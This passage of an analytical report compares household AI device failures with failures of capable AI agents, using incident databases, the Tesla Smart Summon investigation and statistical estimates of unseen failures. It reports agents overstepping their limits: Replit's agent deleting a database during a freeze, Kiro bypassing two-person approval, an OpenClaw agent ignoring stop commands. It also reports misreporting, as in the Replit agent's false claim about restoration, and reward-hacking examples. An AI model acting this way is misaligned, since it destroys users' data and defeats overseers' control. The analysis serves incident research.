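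Volvo said that the missing system would not have stopped the car, because the driver was accelerating, which overrides any active safety system. Better perception alone would therefore not have prevented the harm, although the system's absence makes this look like a robustness failure. Applying the test mechanically would make this a specification failure, which seems wrong because Volvo's designers wanted drivers to be able to override the system, and the driver chose to accelerate towards people.

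The test is only useful when the device selected the harmful action. The Volvo case is better described as misuse, or as a dealer's misunderstanding of what the car could do. It still counts as an incident under the OECD's definition if City Safety counts as AI. Volvo had an interest in blaming the dealer, but its explanation fits the sudden acceleration in the video.

### How the AI Incident Database labels causes

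The AI Incident Database has two sets of labels that could help identify specification failures on a larger scale. The older set, from CSET, uses the classes specification, robustness and assurance. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and others reviewed their work. Of the 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, 45 are labeled specification, 35 robustness and 16 assurance, while 22 are unclear; some incidents have several labels. The annotators rated the harm negligible in 46 incidents and minor in another 19.

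The figure of 45 probably overstates the number of specification failures in the strict sense. CSET's definition covers any behaviour that did not align with the "true intentions" of the designer or operator. Almost every accident fits that description, including those caused by a faulty sensor.

For example, a Knightscope security robot drove down steps into a fountain in Washington in July 2017. *Incident 68* in the AI Incident Database gives it all three labels, but it looks like a plain robustness failure by the perception test, since a robot that detected the steps would presumably have avoided them.

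The newer labels follow the "goals, methods, failures" (GMF) taxonomy, which links a system's purpose, the technology it used and the likely technical cause of its failure. Annotators mark each label as known or potential and can attach a snippet from a news report to justify it, which makes weak evidence easy to spot. In the fountain case, the annotator listed image segmentation, a technique for dividing a picture into objects, as a potential technology. The supporting snippet, a joke from a news article, says only that the robot fell into a fountain.

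The two sets of labels can also disagree. The CSET labels for the dollhouse case, shown in one copy of the AI Incident Database, are robustness and assurance. The GMF labels in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 34* list "unsafe exposure or access" and "misuse" as known failures, and "underspecification" only as one of five potential failures. Neither set treats a bad specification as an established cause, even though the question of whose orders the device should obey seems central to the case.

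Only seven of CSET's 100 incidents involved consumer devices, and the published totals don't show how many of those seven have the specification label. Even if all seven did, they would be too few to show how common specification failures are in household products.

### Side effects without bad goals

Saisubramanian and colleagues study the same household cases as examples of negative side effects, which they define as undesired effects of a system's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. They sort these effects by seven properties instead of by cause.

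| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How serious the effect is, from mild to safety-critical | Splashing a pedestrian is unpleasant, but it would not take a self-driving car off the road |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo it | Paint covers a mark on a wall, but a broken vase stays broken |
| Avoidability | Whether the system can do its task without it | A car can't avoid puddles if every route has them |
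| Frequency | How often it occurs | A robot that dirties rugs does so constantly in a house full of rugs |
| Stochasticity | Whether the same conditions always produce it | A robot that slips may scratch the wall only some of the time |
| Observability | Whether the system can detect the effect or its triggers | A vacuum with only a front bumper can't detect the smear behind it |
| Exclusivity | Whether it prevents the system from finishing its task | The woman's hair stopped the vacuum, but the dog mess did not |

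Readers can identify several of these properties from an ordinary news story or review, though not the cause of a failure. Severity and reversibility correspond to two of the conditions for a low-stakes failure. Observability doesn't quite match the third, because it concerns what the device can detect, while the condition only requires that a person notices the failure in time. Exclusivity helps explain why companies miss some failures before release. A vacuum that spreads dog mess through every room still completes its cleaning cycle, so it will pass a test that checks only for completion.

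The paper's best argument for caution about the word "misaligned" is the example of self-driving cars in Boston that were programmed not to run into obstacles and stopped for seagulls that refused to leave the road. The objective was fine, since people don't want cars to hit birds. The cars lacked the information that edging forward would startle the gulls into moving, and their developers later added it. The perception test leads to the same conclusion, provided perception includes knowing how gulls react. Side effects can also be unavoidable, and a customer who knows about them may accept the product anyway. An unwanted effect is therefore not enough to show that a system had the wrong goal.

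Saisubramanian and colleagues also argue that side effects with significant but not catastrophic consequences are "equally important" to address. Their reasons are that developers already design and test carefully for catastrophes, while smaller side effects are more frequent and often overlooked. The first reason is doubtful as a general claim, and they give no evidence for it. The second is more plausible, and Honig and colleagues' reviews support it. But their argument is about making products people can trust and live with, and it doesn't imply that fixing small side effects makes catastrophes less likely.

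One of the remedies they describe depends on low stakes. The system first finds the best score it can get on its main task, then accepts a limited loss of score, called the slack, to reduce side effects. It learns which effects to avoid from human feedback. In the earlier example, the best score was 40 square metres. With a slack of 4, the vacuum can use any plan that covers at least 36, so it goes around the mess and covers 38. But if the mess blocked the hallway, the vacuum could avoid it only by stopping at 25, which is outside the slack, so it would drive through. Because the method puts the task first, Saisubramanian and colleagues say it is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects.

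They set up a public repository of side effects to give researchers more realistic test cases, and invited anyone to contribute. The copy hosted by Oregon State University has seven entries. Three are about robot vacuums: the dog mess, the hair, and a Roomba that chipped paint off the bottoms of doors. The others are about the dollhouse, the gulls, cars that swerve to find their lane, and Facebook software that wrongly blocked small businesses' advertisements. Saisubramanian contributed six of the entries and Kamar contributed the other.

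The repository repeats some of the press's errors. It calls the South Korean vacuum a Roomba and states as fact that Alexa ordered dollhouses for people watching the broadcast. The entries could still inspire useful tests, since a simulation can test how a vacuum handles dog mess whether or not the original incident happened in Florida. They are less useful as evidence of what real products did.

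### Why reward hacking is rare in these records

The formal definition describes a device that compares actions and takes the one with the highest score. Most of the household devices in these records probably don't work that way. Jones describes the core of the original Roomba's program as two hand-written behaviours. "Cruise" uses no sensor input and drives the robot forward. "Escape" reads the two switches on the front bumper and spins the robot away from whatever it hit. When both send commands at once, code called an arbiter gives Escape priority.

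The finished product had some further behaviours but worked on the same principle. The robot could not determine its position, since a positioning system would have added more than $1,000 to its cost. It therefore could not have planned a route to maximise the area covered. Although the robot had no intentions or intricate plans, observers told Jones that they imagined it did.

A robot vacuum that follows fixed rules can have a specification failure in a loose sense, if its designers wrote a rule that works on most floors but causes harm on one with dog mess. But it can't engage in reward hacking, because it has no score and doesn't search for ways to succeed. Capable agents do, and this difference is the main limit on what their developers can learn from household records. The limit would remain even if the records were complete and accurate.

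In Jones's account, the people came closer to reward hacking than the robot did. A focus group liked a Roomba prototype until its members learned that it used a carpet sweeper instead of a vacuum. They then halved the price they would pay, because they were judging cleaning power by electricity use. The project manager decided that the Roomba must have a vacuum "even if it does nothing", but Jones built a tiny one that did help with the cleaning.

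Jones wrote in 2020 about cheap robots that use as little computing power as possible. Newer vacuums are more sophisticated, and those with cameras that detect pet mess may well use machine learning to do so. But training a detector to recognise mess is different from training a whole robot to find the behaviour that earns the most reward.

In an often repeated story, the owner of a Roomba connected it to a neural network and rewarded it for speed, with a penalty for hitting its bumper sensors. The owner wanted it to move around without bumping into things, but it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

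This would be a clear specification failure. Even with perfect knowledge of the room, the robot would have an incentive to reverse, because only the front bumper affects the score. But the evidence for it is thin. The story appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of reward hacking cases, of which DeepMind (2020) said it had collected around 60. The list traces the story to a single tweet by a user called Custard Smingleigh and credits a Tumblr blog for passing it on. It links to no paper or video for this entry, although it does for many others. The Roomba was also a home experiment, so the story is not evidence of how the product behaves as sold.

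A better documented robot on the same list did something similar. In a 2004 paper on teaching with Lego robots, Peter Vamplew described one that could turn left, turn right or move forward, and earned a reward for staying on a track. It was supposed to follow the track around a curve. Instead, it learned to go backwards along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, even though it had no reverse action. This makes the Roomba story more believable, though it doesn't confirm it. It also suggests that reward hacking doesn't require much intelligence, since a toy robot with three actions learned to do it by trial and error.

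## Edge cases and what can be inferred from them

Reward hacking is hard to find in household records, but robustness failures, in which a device meets conditions it was not prepared for, are much easier. Companies often blame them on "edge cases". In engineering generally, an edge case is a problem that occurs in an extreme situation, such as when a value is at the limit of its range. In work on self-driving cars, the term is looser and can cover rare objects and events, rare combinations of familiar conditions, and common things the designers forgot.

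### Three meanings of "edge case"

A rare input is one that most users never encounter. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, which draws on about 30 years of work on self-driving cars, gives the example of a stop sign that tells drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters. Such signs exist at naval air stations, but a company could drive its cars for years without recording one.

A forgotten common input is ordinary in the world but missing from the tests or the training data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or near construction work. Dark carpets are another example, since many homes have them and one model of robot vacuum mistook them for a drop.

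Some edge cases are rare combinations of familiar things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set includes stop signs, poles and people, but the right action depends on how they relate to each other.

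Combinations are the hardest of the three to test because their number multiplies with each added feature. Suppose a street scene has ten features, such as the weather and the type of sign, and each has four variants. Four well-chosen scenes could include every variant of every feature, but covering every combination would take 4¹⁰ scenes, or just over a million.

In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) prefers a broader definition, under which an edge case is anything that training did not cover well enough, regardless of how rare people think it is. By contrast, Tech Brew (2026) reported that many robotaxi problems, such as trouble with school buses, don't count as edge cases because they are relatively common. Koopman's definition makes it harder for a company to excuse a failure by calling it rare. But Koopman also argues that any mistake a self-driving car makes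 without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. This goes too far because it groups bad objectives with gaps in the training data, which need different fixes.

### The Smart Summon investigation

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets owners move their cars around car parks and private property with a phone app. The car steers itself while the owner watches, and stops when the owner releases a button in the app. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 6 January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists one complaint and at least three media reports of cars that hit posts or parked vehicles, plus 12 complaints about similar crashes with an older version. Tesla had reported no such crashes under the standing crash-reporting order, which covers publicly accessible roads.

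NHTSA closed the investigation, which covered an estimated 2,585,000 cars, on 3 April 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, with no injuries or deaths. Tesla supplied 142 of the incidents and NHTSA's own files contained only 17, so anyone relying on those files would have missed almost nine in ten incidents.

The cars most often hit adjacent parked vehicles, parking gates and short bollards. Most incidents happened early in a session, for example while the car was reversing close to an obstacle or a kerb. The app did not give users a complete view around the car, so they couldn't always tell that it was about to hit something.

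In two of the three crashes that NHTSA described in more detail, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras, but the software did not detect the blockage and the cars drove into unoccupied parked vehicles. The users could see in the app that something was covering a camera, but did not stop the car. In the third crash, a car failed to yield to a gate arm across a garage exit, and the user did not stop it either.

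Tesla sent out six software updates. A public table from NHTSA explains what each one changed:

| Date sent to cars | Change | What it could fix |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 (two updates) | Switched off one camera-blockage detector near closed garage doors, indoors and in tunnels | Errors by one detector in a few settings |
| 20 and 30 January 2025 (one each) | Made the checks on whether the front cameras can see stricter | Blocked front cameras, whether by snow or condensation |
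| 6 February 2025 | Installed a new neural network that estimates which space around the car is occupied | Collisions with many kinds of object |
| 11 September 2025 | Used a separate object detector to respond to gates | Collisions with gates |

NHTSA's closing document dates the last update to 20 November, which is when the table says Tesla added it to newly built cars.

NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, but wrote that closure "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist". Shepardson and Sriram reported for Reuters that the month before, NHTSA had moved a separate investigation of Tesla's wider Full Self-Driving system to a more advanced stage and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

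### Sorting the causes and the fixes

None of the causes NHTSA described was a rare input. Parked cars, gates and bollards are among the most common objects in a car park. Tesla's engineers can hardly have forgotten about them, so it is more likely that the system failed to detect some of them at close range. If so, most of the 97 crashes were not edge cases in any of the three senses.

The snow crashes are closer to cases where a common input was overlooked. Tesla called snow and condensation "corner cases" when it explained its stricter camera checks, but snow on a camera is ordinary in a snowy car park. The crashes also combined two failures, since the software missed the blockage and the user did not intervene. These failures may not have been independent, because the user was watching pictures from the car's own cameras, and snow that hides a parked car from the software can also hide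 it from a user looking at the phone.

The gate-arm crash is hard to classify under the scheme. A gate is a common object, but a moving arm changes where a car can safely drive, so an engineer might treat the arm's position and the car's approach as a combination. The classification depends on what the system had already learned, which isn't in the public documents.

The new occupancy network probably removed the widest class of failures, because a car that can detect that a space is occupied can stop without recognising the object there. Tesla said the network improved detection in general and helped most noticeably with moving gates. The stricter camera checks also apply to causes of a blocked view other than the snow in the two car parks. The September update dealt with only gates, and the two updates of 15 January changed only where Tesla used one detector.

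None of the six descriptions mentions improving the user's view, although the incomplete view contributed to many incidents. It is also unclear how many crashes the updates prevented. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025) asked for the expected and actual reduction in the crash rate from each update, but neither the table of updates nor the closing document includes those figures.

### What a record without injuries can establish

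Suppose every session has the same small chance p of injuring someone. The chance that n independent sessions injure nobody is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a record without injuries would occur less than one time in twenty, so 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

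NHTSA's closing document gives the number of Summon sessions only as "millions." If we assume 2 million for illustration, the upper bound is 1.5 injuries per million sessions. If all 2,585,000 cars used Summon once a week, there could be anywhere from zero to about 200 injuries a year within that bound.

The actual value of n is not public. NHTSA asked Tesla for session counts going back to September 2024. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to keep the number and duration of sessions secret permanently, arguing that competitors could benefit from them. The only rate NHTSA has published is "a fraction of 1%" of sessions leading to an incident. If there were 2 million sessions, the 159 known incidents would be a rate of 0.008 percent, and a rate of 1 percent would mean 20,000 incidents.

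The bound depends on three assumptions that are doubtful here: that the sessions are independent, that the software stays the same and that people report every injury.

Sessions are not independent, because one snowstorm can cover the cameras of thousands of cars that run the same software, and an owner with a bollard beside the parking space may repeat the same manoeuvre every morning. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that some failures are neither random nor independent. In the extreme case where sessions come in groups of ten with identical outcomes, 2 million sessions provide only as much information as 200,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 15 per million.

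The software also changed several times. If only 500,000 of the sessions took place after the last update, the bound for the current version is 6 per million. Earlier sessions would still count if every update made the car safer, but an update can introduce new faults.

People are probably more likely to report an injury than a scraped bumper, but some injuries still go unreported. If people reported only half of all injuries, the bound would double to 3 per million.

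Even with perfect data, the bound on the rate would be the same for bruises and deaths, because neither has happened. Lowering the bound for deaths to one per billion sessions would take 3 billion sessions without a death.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The 3/n rule applies to a particular event that someone has thought to look for, such as an injury. A developer may also want to know how likely the next failure is to be of a completely new type. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents:

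chance that the next incident is of an unseen type ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of incidents, not sessions. If a company has had 100 incidents, and 12 types of incident occurred only once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 12 percent.

To see why this works, we can remove each of the 100 incidents in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 99. It will be missing in exactly 12 cases. If the incidents arrived in random order, each was equally likely to come last, so the last one had a 12 percent chance of being of a new type. The next incident should have about the same chance.

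This estimate is a share of incidents, so a company also needs to know how many sessions those incidents came from to convert it into a risk per session. If there are 50 incidents per million sessions, 12 percent means about six incidents of unseen types per million sessions. The number of unseen types can't be inferred from the estimate, because a rate of six per million could come from one type or from hundreds of much rarer ones.

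*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the idea to software testing by treating a program's behaviours as species that a tester discovers. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a tool that generates huge numbers of inputs to find bugs, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew, but a fuzzer's inputs are not a sample of what people do with a program.

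Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the formula to users instead. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 encounters, the average estimate was 8.1 percent and the true chance of meeting an unseen defect averaged 7.7 percent. They call the estimate an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but it was at least as high as the true value in only 57 percent of samples. A company that relied on one sample could therefore underestimate the risk.

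They also explain why public defect archives are unsuitable. People tend to file a defect once, however many users encounter it, so a common defect may appear only once. An archive that covers many versions of a program also mixes different populations of defects. The AI Incident Database would be even less suitable, because repeats of a known case don't get separate entries. If a researcher treated each entry as a type, every type would appear once, and the estimated chance of a new type would be 100 percent.

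The result also depends on how finely the types are divided. If NHTSA counted the garage gate arm as its own type, it would be a one-off and add about one percentage point to an estimate based on 97 crashes, but if the agency grouped it with the other gates, it would add nothing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a much larger version of this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. The data contained 14 activities, but dividing them by sensor tilt and intensity of movement produced 78 observed states. The estimated share of real use in poorly covered states rose with each division. With still finer divisions, about 95 percent of use fell in states with fewer than five examples. This figure reflects the chosen categories as well as the sensors, and it includes states that had already appeared in the data up to four times.

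### The heavy tail

Koopman argues that fixing failures one at a time may never make self-driving cars safe enough, because unusual situations have a heavy tail. Each situation is very rare, but there are so many that together they cause a large share of the risk. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses a numerical example to compare two possible worlds. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise every million miles on average, and its developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every surprise found.

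| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of types seen | practically all | about 1% |
| Types seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Good–Turing estimate | about 0% | about 99% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |

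The rows on types seen once and the Good–Turing estimate follow from Koopman's figures. Both worlds produce about 1,000 failures, so a developer who only counted failures could not tell the worlds apart, but one who sorted the failures by type could do so immediately. In the world with 100 types, the same types of failure keep recurring, while in the other almost every failure is of a new type and a thousand successful fixes improve safety by only 1 percent.

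Koopman's example shows what a heavy tail would do but doesn't establish that driving has one. The 2018 slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Koopman is more confident in the later article and argues that companies now rely on remote staff because there are too many unusual situations to train for. This reliance is consistent with a heavy tail, but remote staff could also be a cheap way to handle a moderate number of unsolved problems. The companies own most of the incident-by-incident data that would settle the question.

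Smart Summon's public record offers little evidence of a heavy tail of rare crash types. Gates, parked cars and bollards came up repeatedly, which suggests that most of the crashes involved a few common types of obstacle. But car parks are simpler than public roads, and NHTSA did not publish a breakdown of all 159 incidents.

### Whether one fix can remove many cases

The main reply to Koopman is that a learned system may generalise from one fix to similar cases. In the example with 100,000 types, each fix removes only the type that prompted it. If each of the thousand fixes also removed 49 similar types that nobody had seen, with no overlap, half the types would be gone and the distance between surprises would double to 2 million miles. Generalisation would have to be much stronger than that to make the remaining risk small, but the long tail of rare types would no longer make that impossible.

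Koopman partly agrees, writing in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that using observed road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations will help, but that a car must also be able to recognize a surprise. Tesla's occupancy network is a plausible example of a general fix. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from the self-driving technology company Mobileye, describes using generative AI to turn rare failures into targeted training, but a developer's description of its own product is weak evidence that the method works.

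Other fixes fail even in the situation they target. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its robotaxis to stop for school buses. Koopman speculates that training one large network to do the whole driving task makes bad behaviour harder to correct.

Calling in a person doesn't always help either. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a robotaxi sent a remote assistant a query about whether a stopped vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the robotaxi passed the bus. The query was the right one, so training the robotaxi on more pictures of buses would not have corrected the assistant's mistake.

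A developer can check whether a fix generalises by testing it on variants it did not use to make the fix. If it trained a new blockage detector on snow, for example, it should also test the detector on mud and condensation. Repeating the original test isn't enough because of what Koopman, Kane and Black describe as the "pesticide paradox", in which repeated debugging removes the bugs that a set of tests can find but leaves others that differ only slightly.

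The definition of an unseen failure can also account for how well fixes generalise. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) allow developers to count a failure as unseen only if their existing fixes would not have prevented it. A fix that works for a hundred variants of a failure makes all hundred count as seen, while a narrow patch leaves most of them unseen.

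### What carries over

Other companies that build parking systems can learn from the specific Smart Summon cases and should test for snow-covered cameras, short bollards and moving gate arms. Adding these situations to a coding agent's tests would be pointless, because the agent has no camera.

The categories are more widely useful as questions for test designers, who can ask whether their tests leave out something ordinary or whether two familiar conditions become dangerous together. The snow crashes suggest also asking whether the same fault could mislead both the system and its human supervisor. None of this is evidence about how often capable agents fail in these ways, which can only be learned from tests or records of the agents themselves.

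The statistical method carries over most directly, because it doesn't depend on what the system does. Li and colleagues adapted it to decide when a developer has tested an agent enough. A developer who recalculates the ordinary Good–Turing estimate after every test, and stops as soon as it looks low, will sometimes stop because of luck. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound that holds with a chosen probability, however often the developer checks it. On SWE-Chat, a collection of real coding-agent sessions, their bound was tighter than a standard Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

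Before a known behaviour appears in normal use, developers of language models can also estimate how often it will occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely individual queries are to produce the behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities in a small test to a much larger number of queries. The estimate depends on future queries resembling past ones, and on the small test capturing how probabilities are distributed among the riskiest queries.

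A frontier developer that logs its agents' sessions can therefore get much better data for these methods than any public file on robot vacuums or parking features. But the logs don't show how severe a new type of failure would be. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each poorly covered state by the harm a failure there would do, which works if someone can list the states and estimate the harm. Nobody can do that for a type of failure that nobody has imagined. If there is a 12 percent chance that the next failure is new, that failure could be another scraped bumper or something much worse.

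## Whether the same failures occur in capable AI agents

Statistical methods work on any system that keeps logs, but that doesn't mean household products and capable agents fail in the same ways. Two incidents can sound similar and have unrelated causes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* concerns a coding agent that deleted a company's database. Its page lists the security robot that drove into a fountain as a similar incident, based on software that compares the wording of entries. Better detection of steps would have kept the robot out of the fountain, but it would not have stopped the agent from deleting the database.

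A failure carries over from household devices to AI agents if it has the same cause in both and a remedy for one also helps the other. The cause has to be specific enough to suggest a remedy. For example, if a machine had access to something valuable that its task did not require, one remedy is to remove that access, whereas "the machine did something nobody wanted" describes every incident and doesn't help anyone choose a remedy. A cause may lie in the software that chooses the actions or in the controls around it, such as permissions and off switches. Most of the convincing matches between household devices and agents are in the controls.

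### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had put the project under a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it manually.

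Public records differ on the outcome. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes the loss as permanent. A researcher relying on that entry could not count the deletion as a low-stakes failure, because low-stakes failures are repairable.

The public accounts don't establish why the agent ran the command. When Lemkin questioned it, it produced a confession about panicking when its queries came back empty. But a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated like the rest of its output and may be wrong, and this agent had already been wrong about restoring the data. In the AI Incident Database, software labeled the incident "lack of capability or robustness", which could cover a misread instruction, a bug or a badly trained model.

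The reason the command worked is much clearer. The agent was doing development work but could reach the production database, which held the live data, and nothing outside the agent enforced the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes help regardless of why the agent ran the command.

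*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* attributes two later failures to much the same cause. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This let it bypass the two-person approval that such changes normally need, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In the nine-second deletion of April 2026, the Cursor agent used an access token meant for managing web domains that also let it delete the production database and its backups. Narrower access would have prevented or limited all three failures, so this kind of failure does recur across agents.

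When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to the journalist's card. Similarly, one family's Amazon Echo could spend their money at a child's request. The family later added a purchase code, and a code like that would have stopped the egg order too.

### Twelve failure modes at two levels of autonomy

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Canwen Wang and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, is the most systematic comparison of less and more autonomous systems. They searched 3,754 records from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates and irrelevant cases left 695 incidents. They also checked 280 records that the search had skipped and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate,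 the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, but all 23 fitted the existing categories.

The researchers use "agent" broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person took part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the system led while people delegated, approved or watched. They wrote short descriptions of what went wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, then grouped these into 12 failure modes, revising the groups over more than sixteen rounds. An incident can have several failure modes.

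| Failure mode | Low | High | Low-autonomy example | High-autonomy example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | Chatbots posed as licensed therapists | Reddit users took a bot for a person for a week |
| Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | ChatGPT invented Guardian articles | GitHub Copilot allegedly reproduced code without credit |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | An Alexa sent a couple's private conversation to the husband's employee | Claude Cowork removed about 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop |
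| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | An Alexa played loud music at 2 am and its absent owner could not stop it | Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | An image tool lightened a student's skin when she asked for a professional headshot | Operator bought eggs |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | A Deloitte report contained invented research | Lovable's agent put a reversed login check into more than 170 apps |
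| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | Apple Intelligence announced a darts champion before the final | The Cursor agent deleted a database in nine seconds |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | Replika chatbots continued sexual advances after users rejected them | An OpenClaw agent went on deleting emails after its user told it to stop |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | A false Copilot claim about a journalist returned three days after its removal | Google's Antigravity agent wiped a drive and bypassed the recycle bin |
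| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | ChatGPT began using names it had inferred for its users | A Claude vending agent gave away stock until the business went broke |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | Copilot still returned code after its owners had made it private | Kiro inherited an engineer's access |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | A 14-year-old died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot | A Tesla driver held the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes before a fatal crash |

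Every failure mode occurs at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. At low autonomy, the problem is usually a bad output that someone could still check or reject, whereas a highly autonomous system has often already acted, sometimes affecting people who never used it. The Alexa cases and the Tesla crash show that consumer products can have either level of autonomy.

To test their categories, two researchers independently coded 139 incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

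κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, if two coders agree on 96 percent of incidents and would agree on 84 percent by chance, κ is 0.12/0.16, or 0.75. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers' κ ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the 12 modes and was 0.95 for autonomy. These are good scores, but they only show that two people who had written the definitions together applied them the same way. Incidents in the same category may still have different causes.

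### Why the overlap is weak evidence

The method made it very likely that all 12 modes would occur at both levels, so this finding is not strong evidence of carry-over. The researchers built the modes from both low- and high-autonomy incidents, and counted a mode as occurring at a level if it had at least one incident there. The smallest mode, limited visibility, has 38 incidents. If autonomy made no difference to how systems fail, the chance that all 38 would be low-autonomy cases is 0.652³⁸, or less than one in ten million. Even "no timely intervention", with 54 of its 60 incidents at high autonomy, counts as occurring at both levels. The researchers acknowledge that the overlap is "a property of the taxonomy rather than a claim about agents."

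The modes are also so broad that a remedy for one failure may not help with another in the same mode. "Boundary violation" includes both the image tool that lightened a student's skin and the agent that bought eggs. The image tool probably needed different training data or better testing on Asian faces, while the shopping agent needed to ask before spending money.

The two examples of "insufficient control" have the same weakness. The German owner of the Alexa was away from home and could not stop the music by phone, so neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it. A more reliable remote off switch would have solved this, but it would not have saved Lemkin's database, because the instruction to stop was in place before the agent started deleting.

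The OpenClaw agent, which the researchers classified under a different failure mode, is a better match for the Alexa. Its user, who worked on alignment at Meta, watched it delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued. By the time she got to her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. In both cases, the owner could see or learn of the problem but had no working way to stop the system from a phone. Both owners needed an off switch that works remotely and doesn't depend on the system accepting a command. The woman in South Korea whose vacuum kept running while she looked for its power switch needed a similar switch, but one she could reach while lying on the floor.

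The study leaves out many failures that matter for household robots. It covers only incidents between an agent and the people using or encountering it, and most of those incidents involve software. A robot vacuum that mistakes a dark carpet for a staircase would be hard to fit into any of the 12 modes, since the owner understands what it is doing and can stop it at any time. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also more recent, so differences between the two autonomy levels may partly reflect newer products or changes in what journalists report.

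Researchers could test more directly whether the same failures occur in both groups by defining the failure modes from the low-autonomy incidents alone. Coders who had not seen the 242 high-autonomy incidents would then try to assign each one to a mode, with "none of these" as an option. For each match, an engineer would name a remedy for the low-autonomy incident and judge whether it would have prevented the high-autonomy one. If a high proportion of remedies worked for both, that would be much better evidence than a shared category.

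### Failures that don't fit the list of agent risks

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes robots and cars alongside software agents. Its 487 records cover events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and merged 115 duplicates. One person made or settled the original labels, and a second reviewed them all but could see those labels, so there is no measure of independent agreement.

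Most of the records concern attacks or security flaws. Only 92 describe failures without an attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. Household robots mostly fail without an attacker, so these 92 records are the natural place to look for similar failures. Security tests can easily miss failures without an attacker. For example, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely known test of how agents handle malicious instructions, involve an attacker.

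The registry also contains 44 records of machines, such as vehicles and robots, that act in the physical world without using generative AI. Forty-three of them involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues tried to match every record to a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. The risks include attackers redirecting an agent's goals, agents misusing their tools or privileges, and faults spreading from one system to another. The researchers marked 36 records as outside the list's scope, mainly cases in which a system without generative AI failed at perception or planning.

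This counts against the idea that the same failures carry over to AI agents, because household robots often fail at perception and planning. A robot fails to detect an obstacle or picks a bad route around it, and a standard list of ten risks for software agents has no entry for such failures. If they had the same causes as agent failures, at least one of the ten risks should usually have fitted.

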